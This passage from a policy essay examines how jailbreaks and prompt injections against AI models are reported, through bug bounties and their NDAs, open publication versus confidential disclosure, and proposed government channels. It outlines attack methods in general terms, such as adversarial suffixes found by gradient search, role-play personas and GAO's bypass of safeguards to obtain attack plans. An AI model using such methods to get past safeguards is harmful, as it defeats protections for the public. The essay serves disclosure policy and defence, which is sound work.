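The companies also treat leaked system prompts differently from other leaks. Anthropic says techniques for getting Claude to reveal its system prompt are out of scope. It doesn't consider them a cyber security risk or intend to prevent them, and it publishes the prompts itself. Microsoft's Copilot bounty also excludes such attacks. Google's earlier rules accepted them only when the prompt contained sensitive information. That seems the right test for other companies' products. If a shop puts a supplier's password in its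 system prompt, the leak is real even though the shop caused it.

### The same words in different settings

The system prompt example fits a broader argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that nobody can settle whether a model is safe by examining it alone. The harm depends on who uses the output and for what. A phishing email can contain the same text as a genuine business message, with only the link or attachment malicious, and a model asked to write the text can't tell which it is for. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as filters that check incoming mail.

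Anthropic describes much of the work of professional security testers as "high-risk dual use" because the same tasks are useful to attackers. The difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation, which Claude Fable 5's classifiers mostly can't check. Anthropic therefore aims to block these tasks for everybody until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong argument against treating every forbidden answer as a defect, but it doesn't show that developers can ignore jailbreak reports. A commercial assistant is a model inside a larger system, in which the company can see an account's history, run classifiers, restrict some abilities to approved customers and ban people. A report that a jailbreak gets past all of these controls describes a failure of that system. The argument is also weaker where outside defences are poor.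 A mail filter can stop a phishing message after a model has written it, but there are fewer chances to stop someone who has learned how to make a biological weapon.

### What 264 companies' policies accept

Piao and colleagues tested how widely companies hold the developers' view. They drew 264 distinct companies from product lists in nine AI categories published by the market research firm Gartner. The sample included model developers, makers of AI apps and providers of data science tools, but not firms that only put a chatbot on their website. The researchers checked standard contact files, bounty platforms, web search results and each company's own site for a way to report vulnerabilities.

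Ninety-six of the 264 companies (36 per cent) had no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind. The overall figure is a poor guide to the best-known chatbots, because only 8 per cent of model providers lacked a channel, compared with 68 per cent of data science and machine-learning platforms.

Only 48 of the 264 (18 per cent) mentioned AI risks in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text from those 48 into 422 passages and labelled each by topic. Two researchers independently labelled 100 randomly chosen passages and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (the measure corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). One researcher labelled the rest.

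Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of the 14 policies that mentioned it (71 per cent), jailbreaking in 3 of 11 (27 per cent), and unauthorised data access or actions in all 17. This pattern fits the view that a security flaw needs a victim on the other side of a trust boundary. But the numbers are small. If two more companies had accepted jailbreaks, the figure for jailbreaking would have been 45 per cent.

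Companies that excluded some kind of AI problem most often said it had no demonstrable impact (eight companies) or was expected behaviour (seven). Five cited poor reproducibility and four cited low risk. Only two said they couldn't patch the problem, although supporters of disclosure find this objection the hardest to answer.

Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 companies).** These say how they handle AI reports. Nine, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports and explain the rules in detail. Another 29 just add AI products or attacks to their ordinary lists. The other eight, including OpenAI at the time, send AI problems to a separate, unpaid channel.
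- **Silent (115 companies).** These accept vulnerability reports but have not updated their policies to mention AI. They may still act on an AI report. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.
- **Restrictive (103 companies).** These include the 96 with no channel and seven that explicitly refuse AI reports.

The labels can be misleading, because a "proactive" company may exclude jailbreaks, as Google does, and most "restrictive" companies have expressed no view on AI flaws. The study covers policies only up to August 2025, before Google's AI bounty and OpenAI's safety bounty opened.

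### Whether the finder has anywhere to go

For the 96 companies without a channel, what counts as a security flaw hardly matters, because a finder can't easily report a stolen password either. Most of the large developers have somewhere to send a jailbreak, but a finder often can't expect an answer. Barton-Cooper got only an automatic reply from SpaceXAI's safety address. Google lets users label a response as offensive or unsafe through a thumbs-down button, and it warns on its separate form for legal complaints that submitting the form doesn't guarantee any action.

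Piao and colleagues compared the policies with about 320 public incidents involving the companies in their study. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, but only 5 per cent of companies accepted reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. The comparison probably exaggerates the mismatch, since the incident database relies heavily on news reports and a company may fix a security hole before any journalist hears of it. The researchers recommend that companies at least track these problems through dedicated safety reporting and monitoring, but don't argue that bug bounties should cover them.

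A separate safety channel would address much of the developers' case. A company could accept jailbreak reports without calling them vulnerabilities, paying for them, or having its security engineers sort them. The channel could also collect the metadata Google wants. Microsoft asks anyone reporting a Copilot vulnerability to include the conversation ID, which the finder gets by typing a short command into the chat. A jailbreak form could have fields for the same ID and a description of the method.

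The channel would also need to be easy to find and able to forward reports. Anthropic's disclosure policy of February 2025 and its bounty rules of May 2026 give different email addresses for jailbreaks. OpenAI handles misfiled reports better, because its safety and security teams can move them between the two bounties.

A different team would still receive a large number of reports. A company can reduce that number by accepting only serious jailbreaks that are quick to check. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked approved researchers for one universal jailbreak that would make ChatGPT Agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks. Staff can check such a claim with a fixed set of questions, and reports of rude poems would not qualify. A jailbreak that gets ChatGPT Agent to answer only one of the ten would not qualify either, even if the answer is dangerous.

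## Open publication and confidential reporting

Researchers signed a non-disclosure agreement before joining OpenAI's bounty for ChatGPT Agent. It covered everything they found, including a jailbreak that got the model to answer only one question out of ten and earned no reward. Anyone outside the programme who found the same jailbreak could post it on social media immediately.

Some researchers publish whatever they find, while the companies that run bounties want findings kept private, sometimes permanently. The disagreement matters most for dangerous jailbreaks, where it depends largely on how much a published prompt helps an attacker who could also find help elsewhere.

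### The case for publishing

Zou and colleagues (2023) published an automated attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program searches for a string of characters that, when added after a harmful request, makes the model likely to start its answer with an agreeable phrase. Wei and colleagues exploited the same weakness by hand. The search uses gradients, which indicate how changing each token would change the model's output, so it has to run on a model whose weights are public. The strings mostly look like gibberish. Strings found on open models also worked on commercial models whose weights the researchers had never seen.

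The researchers told the companies that hosted those commercial models about the technique before publishing the paper and the code. They argued that the technique was easy to implement and resembled earlier work, and that any dedicated team would have thought of it. Because handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely, they thought publishing theirs would add little direct harm "for the time being". They expected the examples in the paper to stop working, but didn't know how, or whether, anyone could fix the underlying problem.

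Publication clearly helped other researchers. The paper came with AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing models, and Owiredu-Ashley was still using its 520 requests three years later. A private report to three or four companies would not have produced a shared test. The argument that publication would do little harm is weaker now. Zou and colleagues warned that the risks would grow as people gave models more autonomy, and agents now operate computers, so a researcher with a new attack can't simply rely on the 2023 judgement.

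Publishing also puts pressure on developers, because a company can hardly claim ignorance of a jailbreak that thousands of people have seen. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release, and has personal contacts at others. Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. They suspect that fear of lawsuits is one reason. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a danger could later help someone prove that the company was negligent, which gives the company a reason not to acknowledge a report. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't show that any company ignored a report for this reason.

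The person best known for publishing jailbreaks openly is the pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator. In August 2025 OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, and offered $500,000 in a contest for finding new risks in them. Dataconomy's *new openai models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reports that Pliny announced a jailbreak on X instead of submitting it privately. OpenAI had said that the models resisted standard jailbreak tests about as well as its o4-mini model, and the post gave the public an early reason to doubt how much those tests proved. Delaying publication would have achieved less than usual because the weights were already public.

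Publishing prompts also lets outsiders settle disputes over whether a jailbreak worked. When Pliny claimed in June 2026 to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the posted examples didn't prove it, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Without the full prompts, nobody else could test the claim. But even Pliny doesn't publish everything, and withheld a universal jailbreak the following month.

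### The case for keeping a finding private

A jailbreak prompt is itself the exploit, so an attacker can use it as soon as it is published. If the model's answer contains instructions for a weapon, anyone who saved it on the first day still has those instructions, even if the developer blocks the prompt within three days.

Developers need time to fix a jailbreak, even when they act quickly. They have to reproduce it, work out what its variants have in common, adjust a classifier and check that the new version doesn't block too many harmless requests. Blocking only the exact text would be faster, but an attacker could get round that by changing a few words.

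Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticize bounty NDAs, but they agree with the companies that posting a powerful jailbreak on social media isn't safe. They write that attackers could use it to collect dangerous information before a fix arrives. They object to how long the secrecy lasts and how much it covers, and would accept an embargo.

Confidentiality also lets a company give testers more help. A company that wants outsiders to attack its biological safeguards has to tell them which answers would count as a success. Publishing those criteria would show attackers what the company most wants to protect.

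Another reason for confidential reporting is that researchers can be paid for what they find. Anthropic has argued that if researchers have no legitimate, well-paid way to report jailbreaks, a malicious researcher may sell them on a black market. Nobody seems to have published good evidence on the size of that market, but people have long bought unreported software flaws.

### What bounty hunters agree to

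Anthropic's current scheme grew out of a smaller one. In 2024 the company invited selected researchers to attack unreleased safeguards and paid up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in high-risk areas such as weapons and cyber security, according to HackerOne's *Anthropic Expands Their Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now runs all year and focuses on biological threats. Anyone can apply. Accepted applicants sign an NDA and receive a set of harmful biological questions, along with free access to a model that has the same classifiers as the company's latest public one. They then look for a single technique that gets detailed answers across the set. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the answers are. The company uses an internal grading guide and has sole discretion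 over the result.

Participants may tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to reveal any jailbreak (even one that Anthropic has fixed), the questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models, or the names of other participants. But Anthropic may indefinitely use, share or publish whatever participants submit, for purposes such as safety research and model development.

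OpenAI's biological bounties also require an application and an NDA, which covers prompts, the model's answers, findings and communications. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got it to answer all ten using several jailbreaks. OpenAI later ran a similar bounty for GPT-5.5.

Anyone, including people outside these programmes, can use the form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page to report a universal jailbreak for biological threats, though Anthropic doesn't promise on that page to reply or to agree a publication date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they say that outsiders have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

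| Route | Who can use it | Payment | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biological bounty | accepted applicants | up to $35,000 | nothing about the findings without consent |
| OpenAI's biological bounties | accepted applicants | up to $25,000 in 2025 | nothing about the findings without consent |
| Anthropic's biological reporting form | anyone | none mentioned | no terms given |
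| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | anyone | none | the findings, at a time agreed with Anthropic |

The bounty terms are much stricter than coordinated disclosure in software, where the embargo is temporary and the finder can warn others affected in the meantime. Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked "Why would anyone ever sign an NDA" just to tell a company what is wrong with it, perhaps without pay.

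If a participant finds a jailbreak that works on both Claude and Gemini and submits it to Anthropic, they may not be allowed to tell Google, because the NDA doesn't clearly permit reports to other developers. Anthropic could tell Google instead, since Anthropic's terms let it share what people submit.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, has arranged an agreement under which members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can exchange information about jailbreaks and ways to stop them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement regularly and disclose how much they use it. Outsiders can't currently tell whether members share jailbreaks weekly or hardly ever. The agreement doesn't help developers outside the forum or customers choosing between products.

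Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme, which opened in July 2026, requires no NDA and is much closer to ordinary software practice. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure. After the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had strong reason to show that it could handle jailbreak reports.

Another, better reason may be that a warning about a cyber jailbreak lets companies strengthen their networks, while a warning about a biological one gives the public little to act on. That could justify keeping a biological prompt secret for much longer than a cyber one, but it doesn't explain why someone should need permission to say they found a jailbreak that Anthropic has since fixed.

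Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA that would cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let the finder describe the work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. The finder could also notify governments and any other developer whose model was affected. This would preserve most of what secrecy protects, and the main downside for the companies would be some embarrassment.

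Critics also warn that strict terms drive good testers away. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, commenters on Hacker News complained that the NDA silenced participants and left them without recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One commenter with relevant interests wrote that signing was "a lot to ask". A few forum comments are weak evidence, since people who were happy to sign had less reason to post. The number of qualified people who decline an invitation would be better evidence, but the companies have not published it.

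### What a published prompt gives an attacker

People reuse jailbreaks that others have posted. Owiredu-Ashley cites a study by Shen and colleagues of publicly shared prompts, in which the most common approaches were role-play, fictional settings and invented personas. Testers also use this material, and FAR.AI built its universal jailbreaks from techniques that were already public. An attacker could have done the same, so a published technique may remain useful for building new jailbreaks after developers have blocked the original prompt.

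Jailbreaks also transfer between models, though not reliably. 0DIN (2026), a bounty programme for AI flaws, lists one, rated low in severity, that affected 12 models from six makers, including Alibaba, Google, Meta and Mistral. Transfer makes publication riskier because a published prompt stays useful until the slowest developer has fixed its model. If a model's weights are public, the prompt may keep working on it indefinitely.

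There is less evidence about criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking to help them fix weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

They are evidence of use, however, and evidence of added harm would also need to show that the attackers got the jailbreak from a publication instead of inventing it, that the model's answers were correct, and that the answers helped with something the attackers could not have done otherwise. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't identify a published prompt that either group used, or an attack that would have failed without one. The Boko Haram report suggests that the group thinks the skill is worth teaching. It may be learning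 general methods, in which case withholding individual prompts would be less effective.

Attackers can also choose a model that doesn't refuse. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reported on Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto that advertises AI that "doesn't say no". Its latest model, released at the end of August 2026, is a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. The Chinese company Z.ai had released the original that same month. Anyone who wants help at GLM-5.3's level can use Abliteration's version.

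One practical way to judge capability gain, meaning what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools already available, is to compare the jailbroken model with Abliteration's. A jailbreak may add a lot if the model is much stronger, but it adds almost nothing if the model is weaker, however shocking the answers look. The gain also shrinks as unguarded models improve, so a prompt that deserves secrecy this year may not deserve it in two years, though an NDA with no end date would still require it.

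### When publication does more good than harm

A rough calculation shows why sensible people disagree. Suppose a finder reports a jailbreak privately. While the developer works on a fix for T days, n attackers discover the jailbreak for themselves and use it. If the finder publishes instead, N attackers use it, but embarrassment makes the developer fix it in t days. Counting in attacker-days, publication reduces misuse if

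N·t < n·T

If 5 people discover the prompt independently and a private fix takes 90 days, private reporting results in 450 attacker-days. If 200 people use the published prompt for 3 days, publication results in 600, which is worse. But if the developer ignores the private report for a year, the private figure rises to 1,825 and publication is much better. These numbers are invented, but the answer depends strongly on whether developers act on private reports.

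Publication also has benefits that don't depend on a faster fix, such as better research and a better-informed public. Call their value B, and call the harm from each attacker-day g, which depends on the capability gain. Publication is worthwhile if

B > g·(N·t − n·T)

When g is close to zero, almost any benefit is enough to justify full publication. Full publication was therefore reasonable for many early jailbreaks, and it still is for a trick that produces rude poems. When g is large, whether full publication is justified depends on the two exposure figures.

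Counting days works best for attackers who need continued access, such as a criminal using a model to break into one company after another. It works badly for weapons instructions, because one day may be enough to collect everything. In that case, the finder should compare how many people would get the information under each choice. Publication will usually give it to more people, however quickly the developer responds, unless the developer ignores a private report for so long that just as many attackers find the jailbreak themselves. Counting also treats all attackers alike, although one competent group may matter more than 200 curious teenagers.

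Coordinated disclosure tries to get the benefits of both open publication and confidential reporting. The deadline limits T, and by the time many people see the prompt, it should no longer work on the models whose developers received the report. The remaining danger comes from models that nobody has fixed.

Developers already have much of the data needed to settle the dispute. They could use their logs to count how many accounts sent a given jailbreak, including slightly reworded versions, before and after its publication. They could use their records of reports and updates to measure how long fixes took after private and public reports. To estimate the capability gain, specialists could compare the jailbroken model's answers with those from an unguarded model such as Abliteration's. A group of developers could even randomly assign low-severity jailbreaks to publication after 30 or 90 days,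 then count the accounts that tried each one. No developer seems to have released such figures.

### Publishing part of a finding

Finders can disclose only part of what they found. At a minimum, they or the developer can say that a jailbreak exists and how much work it took. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, a result that OpenAI included in the model's system card, the document describing its tests and risks. The public learns that a skilled team can break the safeguards quickly, but outsiders can't repeat the work, and attackers learn which model may be worth attacking.

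Another option is to delay publication. The finder of the 0DIN jailbreak disclosed it on 18 December 2025, and 0DIN published its entry 204 days later, on 10 July 2026. A delay that long gives developers ample time to respond, but it makes the finding harder to check because they may have changed or withdrawn the affected models. One of the 12 affected models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was already about ten months old when the finder disclosed the jailbreak.

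Many researchers describe the method but withhold the prompt. Owiredu-Ashley published code, scores and the judges' reasoning, but described the successful attacks only in general terms. The exact prompts are available only on request, as are summaries of two of the five goals. Readers can check the scoring and repeat the general procedure, but they can't repeat the four successful attacks. If another team tries and fails, it won't know whether the developers have improved their models or its own prompts are worse.

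Owiredu-Ashley withheld the prompts in case they helped attackers, and did not notify the developers, reasoning that these ways of framing a request were already well known. Those decisions are hard to reconcile, because prompts that could help an attacker could also help a developer train a classifier. The project also released the attacker model, which anyone with the hardware to run it can use to write new prompts, so withholding the old ones may have protected very little.

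A finder can disclose more about how a jailbreak works without releasing a working prompt. For example, if the jailbreak has six components, the finder can remove one at a time and report how far the success rate falls, identifying the components only by number. Other researchers would learn whether the attack depends on one component or a combination, but they still couldn't test the explanation.

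Schwarz redacted the model's answers by replacing details such as system commands, file paths and password locations with neutral placeholders, but kept the order of the steps. Readers can see that the model produced a plan instead of a general explanation, but not whether the plan would have worked. This matters because a judge may count a confident but useless answer as a success. For some weapons, the order of the steps may itself be dangerous, in which case placeholders aren't enough.

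Schwarz therefore keeps two sets of records. The public one contains the protocol, edited prompts, scoring rules and summary results. Peer reviewers and the affected developers can get the full transcripts in confidence. This lets a few people check the findings against the full record, but everyone else has to take their word for it. Sharing the transcripts also creates more copies of the dangerous material, any of which could leak.

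Schwarz also offers reviewers and developers a cryptographic commitment, which lets them confirm that they have all received the same unaltered archive. A finder could publish one too. The usual method puts the file through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. Changing a single letter produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. In symbols, the finder publishes

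c = H(r, m)

where H is the hash function, m is the file and r is a long random number that the finder keeps secret. Without r, someone who suspected that m was one of a thousand known prompts could hash all thousand and look for a match. When the embargo ends, the finder releases r and m, and anyone can check that they produce c.

The commitment then proves that the finder had this exact file when c appeared, which helps in a dispute over who found a jailbreak first. It can't show that the jailbreak worked, so someone independent still has to run the prompt before the developer changes the model. A dishonest finder could also publish commitments to a hundred untested prompts and later reveal only the one that succeeded, so readers need to know how many commitments the finder made.

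## The case for reporting to governments

When a finding is relevant to national security, some people want a public body to check it independently. That body would reproduce the attack, try it on other developers' models and warn anyone at risk.

Governments can give warnings that companies and the people who find jailbreaks can't easily give. A government that learns of a weapons jailbreak could ask suppliers of dangerous materials to look out for strange orders, or tell power companies what kind of attack to expect, whereas the public can do little with the news. Governments also employ specialists with security clearances, who can test whether a model's answer would work while limiting how much further it spreads.

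Developers can already try a jailbreak on a competitor's public product. Anthropic did so after the Fable 5 suspension and reported that weaker models could do what Fable had done when jailbroken. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, so a neutral tester would have been easier to believe.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, has shown that a public body can do part of this work. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes secret tests of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini that spring. The requests triggered safeguards on all four, but GAO got past them with common techniques and obtained an attack plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. GAO then asked experts which parts it could safely check, confirmed the plans through research, surveillance and interviews, and spoke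 to all four companies.

Few outside testers could check a model's answers so thoroughly. But GAO gave each platform only one of two scenarios, so the results don't show whether a technique that worked on one platform would have worked on the others. The report came out in October, about six months after the tests, which is too slow for an urgent warning.

### The process CNAS proposed

In June 2026 CNAS proposed a permanent process for jailbreaks, run by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and the National Security Agency (NSA). It has four parts:

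1. The two agencies would meet model developers every month to compare the state of attack and defence. Each side has been ahead at times, and officials need to know which is ahead now before they can judge a new report.
2. A single intake process would take in new jailbreaks, reproduce them and their variants, and test them on models from across the industry. It would share the results within the government and authorise public disclosure in a way that limits the risk.
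3. The agencies would assess how many topics the jailbreak covers, whether it lasts through long tasks, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people could get hold of it.
4. The government would match its response to the assessment. It could ask for a patch or a broader repair of the safeguards, limit access to users with verified identities, or cut off public access. It could also help likely targets improve their defences.

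Under this process, a jailbreak that works on one request and gives an attacker nothing new would probably lead to a patch without an announcement. If someone posted a universal jailbreak that let a model carry out long cyber attacks, the government might restrict the model and warn hospitals the same day.

The proposal is short and leaves out some important rules. CNAS sets no deadlines and doesn't say who may submit a report, whether the agencies must always tell the developer, or what would happen to a finder who published without authorisation. If the NSA's approval became compulsory, finders would no longer be free to go public, as they are when they report to CERT/CC, and developers would have one less reason to act quickly.

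### What the US government has built

The United States does have a new clearinghouse, but it is for software vulnerabilities. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with the NSA, the cyber security agency CISA and others. Its job is to coordinate scanning, confirm vulnerabilities and help distribute patches. The order does not mention jailbreaks and treats AI mainly as a tool for finding flaws in other software. An ordinary bug in an AI product would fit the clearinghouse's job, but a report that a model will help plan an attack has no clear place there.

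The clearinghouse opened in July under the name Gold Eagle, and the White House (2026) said it had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, the Treasury manages it, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute helped build a platform for outside reports. Gold Eagle mostly coordinates and doesn't order companies to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought the government's promises were overblown but expected some help with deciding what to patch first. According to *Policy Pulse*,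 Ilona Cohen of HackerOne had warned before the launch that such a body could look like a clearinghouse but function "like a committee" and stall once it reached the hard part.

CAISI knows more about jailbreaks than most agencies, since it helped find the ChatGPT Agent flaws and has tested Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI has testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. Yet the White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, according to *Policy Pulse*.

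It is also poorly equipped to run a national intake point. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a centre with a new name (CAISSI), no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The centre can still warn developers in private, but outsiders cannot tell how often or how well it does so.

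The same executive order set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence. Officials finished the framework by their August deadline, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The White House then declined to publish it, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. In October two senators, Cantwell and Rounds, called for mandatory standards and independent testing instead, according to Johnson (2026) in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*.

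The closest thing to a reporting channel for jailbreaks themselves is a company's promise. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic committed to investigating significant jailbreaks quickly, notifying the appropriate officials, and sharing the new safeguards so the government can test them. It also agreed to take part in the clearinghouse. These commitments are useful, but Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant and set no deadline for notifying anyone.

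Britain's tester, UK AISI, is better funded. In July 2026 it and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, four days before the developer was due to release the weights. Neither institute had early access. According to *Policy Pulse*, Kimi K3 achieved full code execution on none of 41 realistic hacking tasks, while leading models averaged 20. The two governments showed that they could test another country's model quickly and publish the result, though they measured its hacking ability, not its safeguards.

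UK AISI's work on GPT-5.6 was closer to what CNAS has in mind. Some of the universal jailbreaks it found let the model complete long hacking tasks. But *Policy Pulse* points out that CISA, whose job includes protecting American infrastructure, did not have UK AISI's access. One government can still find a dangerous jailbreak that another would have to warn hospitals about.

### What the law makes developers report

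If a researcher finds a jailbreak that produces detailed weapons instructions and tells only the developer, and nobody misuses it, the laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU do not appear to require anyone to tell the government.

California's law, in force since January 2026, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Two involve death or injury, one after a theft of model weights and the other after a loss of control. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over a billion dollars of damage in one incident. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In a jailbreak the user deceives the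 model, so the researcher's finding fits none of the four.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four categories. Illinois's law closely follows both states' definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so the answer there is very probably the same. The Illinois and New York laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

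The EU has two relevant laws. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, which the Act defines by their results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report actively exploited vulnerabilities. A researcher's private test isn't exploitation by an attacker, and a jailbreak may not count as a vulnerability.

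| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Must it report the harmless jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | no |
| New York RAISE Act | critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | no |
| Illinois SB 315 | critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | very probably not |
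| EU AI Act | serious incidents | without undue delay | no |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | actively exploited vulnerabilities | 24 hours for the first notice | no |

All these duties fall on companies, not researchers. California and New York must also let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but officials have to review only the developers' reports. A researcher could still report the jailbreak, but would have little reason to expect a reply.

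The laws are designed to record harm after it occurs, but the kind of intake CNAS proposes would have to work before then. A duty to report every jailbreak would flood agencies with trivial cases, such as models writing rude poems. A duty limited to universal jailbreaks that provide a large capability gain in weapons or hacking would produce far fewer reports, all of the kind that supporters of state intake care about.

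### Why people distrust a government channel

The Fable 5 suspension is the obvious example of a government that may have overreacted. Soon afterwards, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to the best American models endangered the country's lead, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). CNAS instead blames the lack of a reliable process for judging the jailbreak before officials acted. That is persuasive up to a point, but CNAS accepts that its proposed process wouldn't make the government's decisions, and a minister or president can ignore a good assessment.

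Officials could also favour some companies. CNBC reported that the lists of partners with early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would now need government approval. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said participation was voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The request to OpenAI is some evidence that officials weren't singling out Anthropic. But they cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release in July, even though UK AISI's jailbreaks of it were broader than the one reported in Fable 5. Two cases are too few to show favouritism, but nobody can rule it out without published criteria. A company could also report a jailbreak of a rival's model to try to get it restricted. Testing every leading model the same way would make that tactic less attractive, because the company's own model might fail too.

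Another worry is that an intelligence agency will keep reported flaws to itself. The NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years without telling the company. Its attack tool leaked in 2017, and attackers built it into the WannaCry worm, which disrupted hospitals in Britain. An agency has less reason to hoard jailbreaks, because it can ask an American developer for a model with fewer safeguards, or run an open model. Prompt injections are more tempting to keep, since a flaw like EchoLeak would be valuable to any spy service. Supporters of reporting to governments can answer this worry with a rule that the developer gets each report at the same time as the government, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for their clearinghouse.

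Foreign researchers have particular reason to be cautious. The June order does not protect people who report in good faith. While the Fable 5 directive was in force, a tester in Berlin or Bangalore could not lawfully have repeated a finding for an agency that asked about it. Foreign researchers could report to UK AISI or a private coordinator instead, if either had an agreed way to pass the report on.

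### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, China has required companies that provide network products to report vulnerabilities in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. The rule encourages researchers to report to the ministry but doesn't require it. It generally forbids them to publish before a fix is available, or to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as such a vulnerability. If it does, a researcher in Shanghai could report one to Anthropic but not to CAISI.

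In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used all over the world. This was ordinary coordinated disclosure, but China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the government as well.

Critics think China uses some of these reports for spying. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* linked the rule to a rise in attacks by Chinese groups using previously unknown flaws. The timing fits, but those groups were also growing more skilled, and Microsoft couldn't show that any particular attack came from a report to the ministry.

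The EU's 24-hour deadline is shorter than China's, but the EU's duty begins only once attackers are using a vulnerability, when it is no longer secret, while China's covers flaws that nobody has exploited. The EU also doesn't stop researchers from sharing their findings abroad. Even so, a government database of unpatched flaws is a target for thieves in any country. *Policy Pulse* noted in July that the EU's reporting platform had not had a public test, with seven weeks left before companies would have to use it.

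Defenders of the CNAS approach can fairly say that it differs from China's, since CNAS proposes no duty on researchers and no ban on telling foreigners. The power to authorise disclosure most resembles the Chinese rule. A fixed embargo, after which the finder may publish, would remove most of the resemblance.

### How to tell whether a channel works

Official statistics will be a poor measure of how many dangerous jailbreaks researchers find. California must publish its first annual summary of critical safety incidents by January 2027, and New York must follow a year later. A jailbreak that has caused no harm doesn't count as a critical safety incident, so both reports could show zero in a year when researchers found dozens of dangerous jailbreaks.

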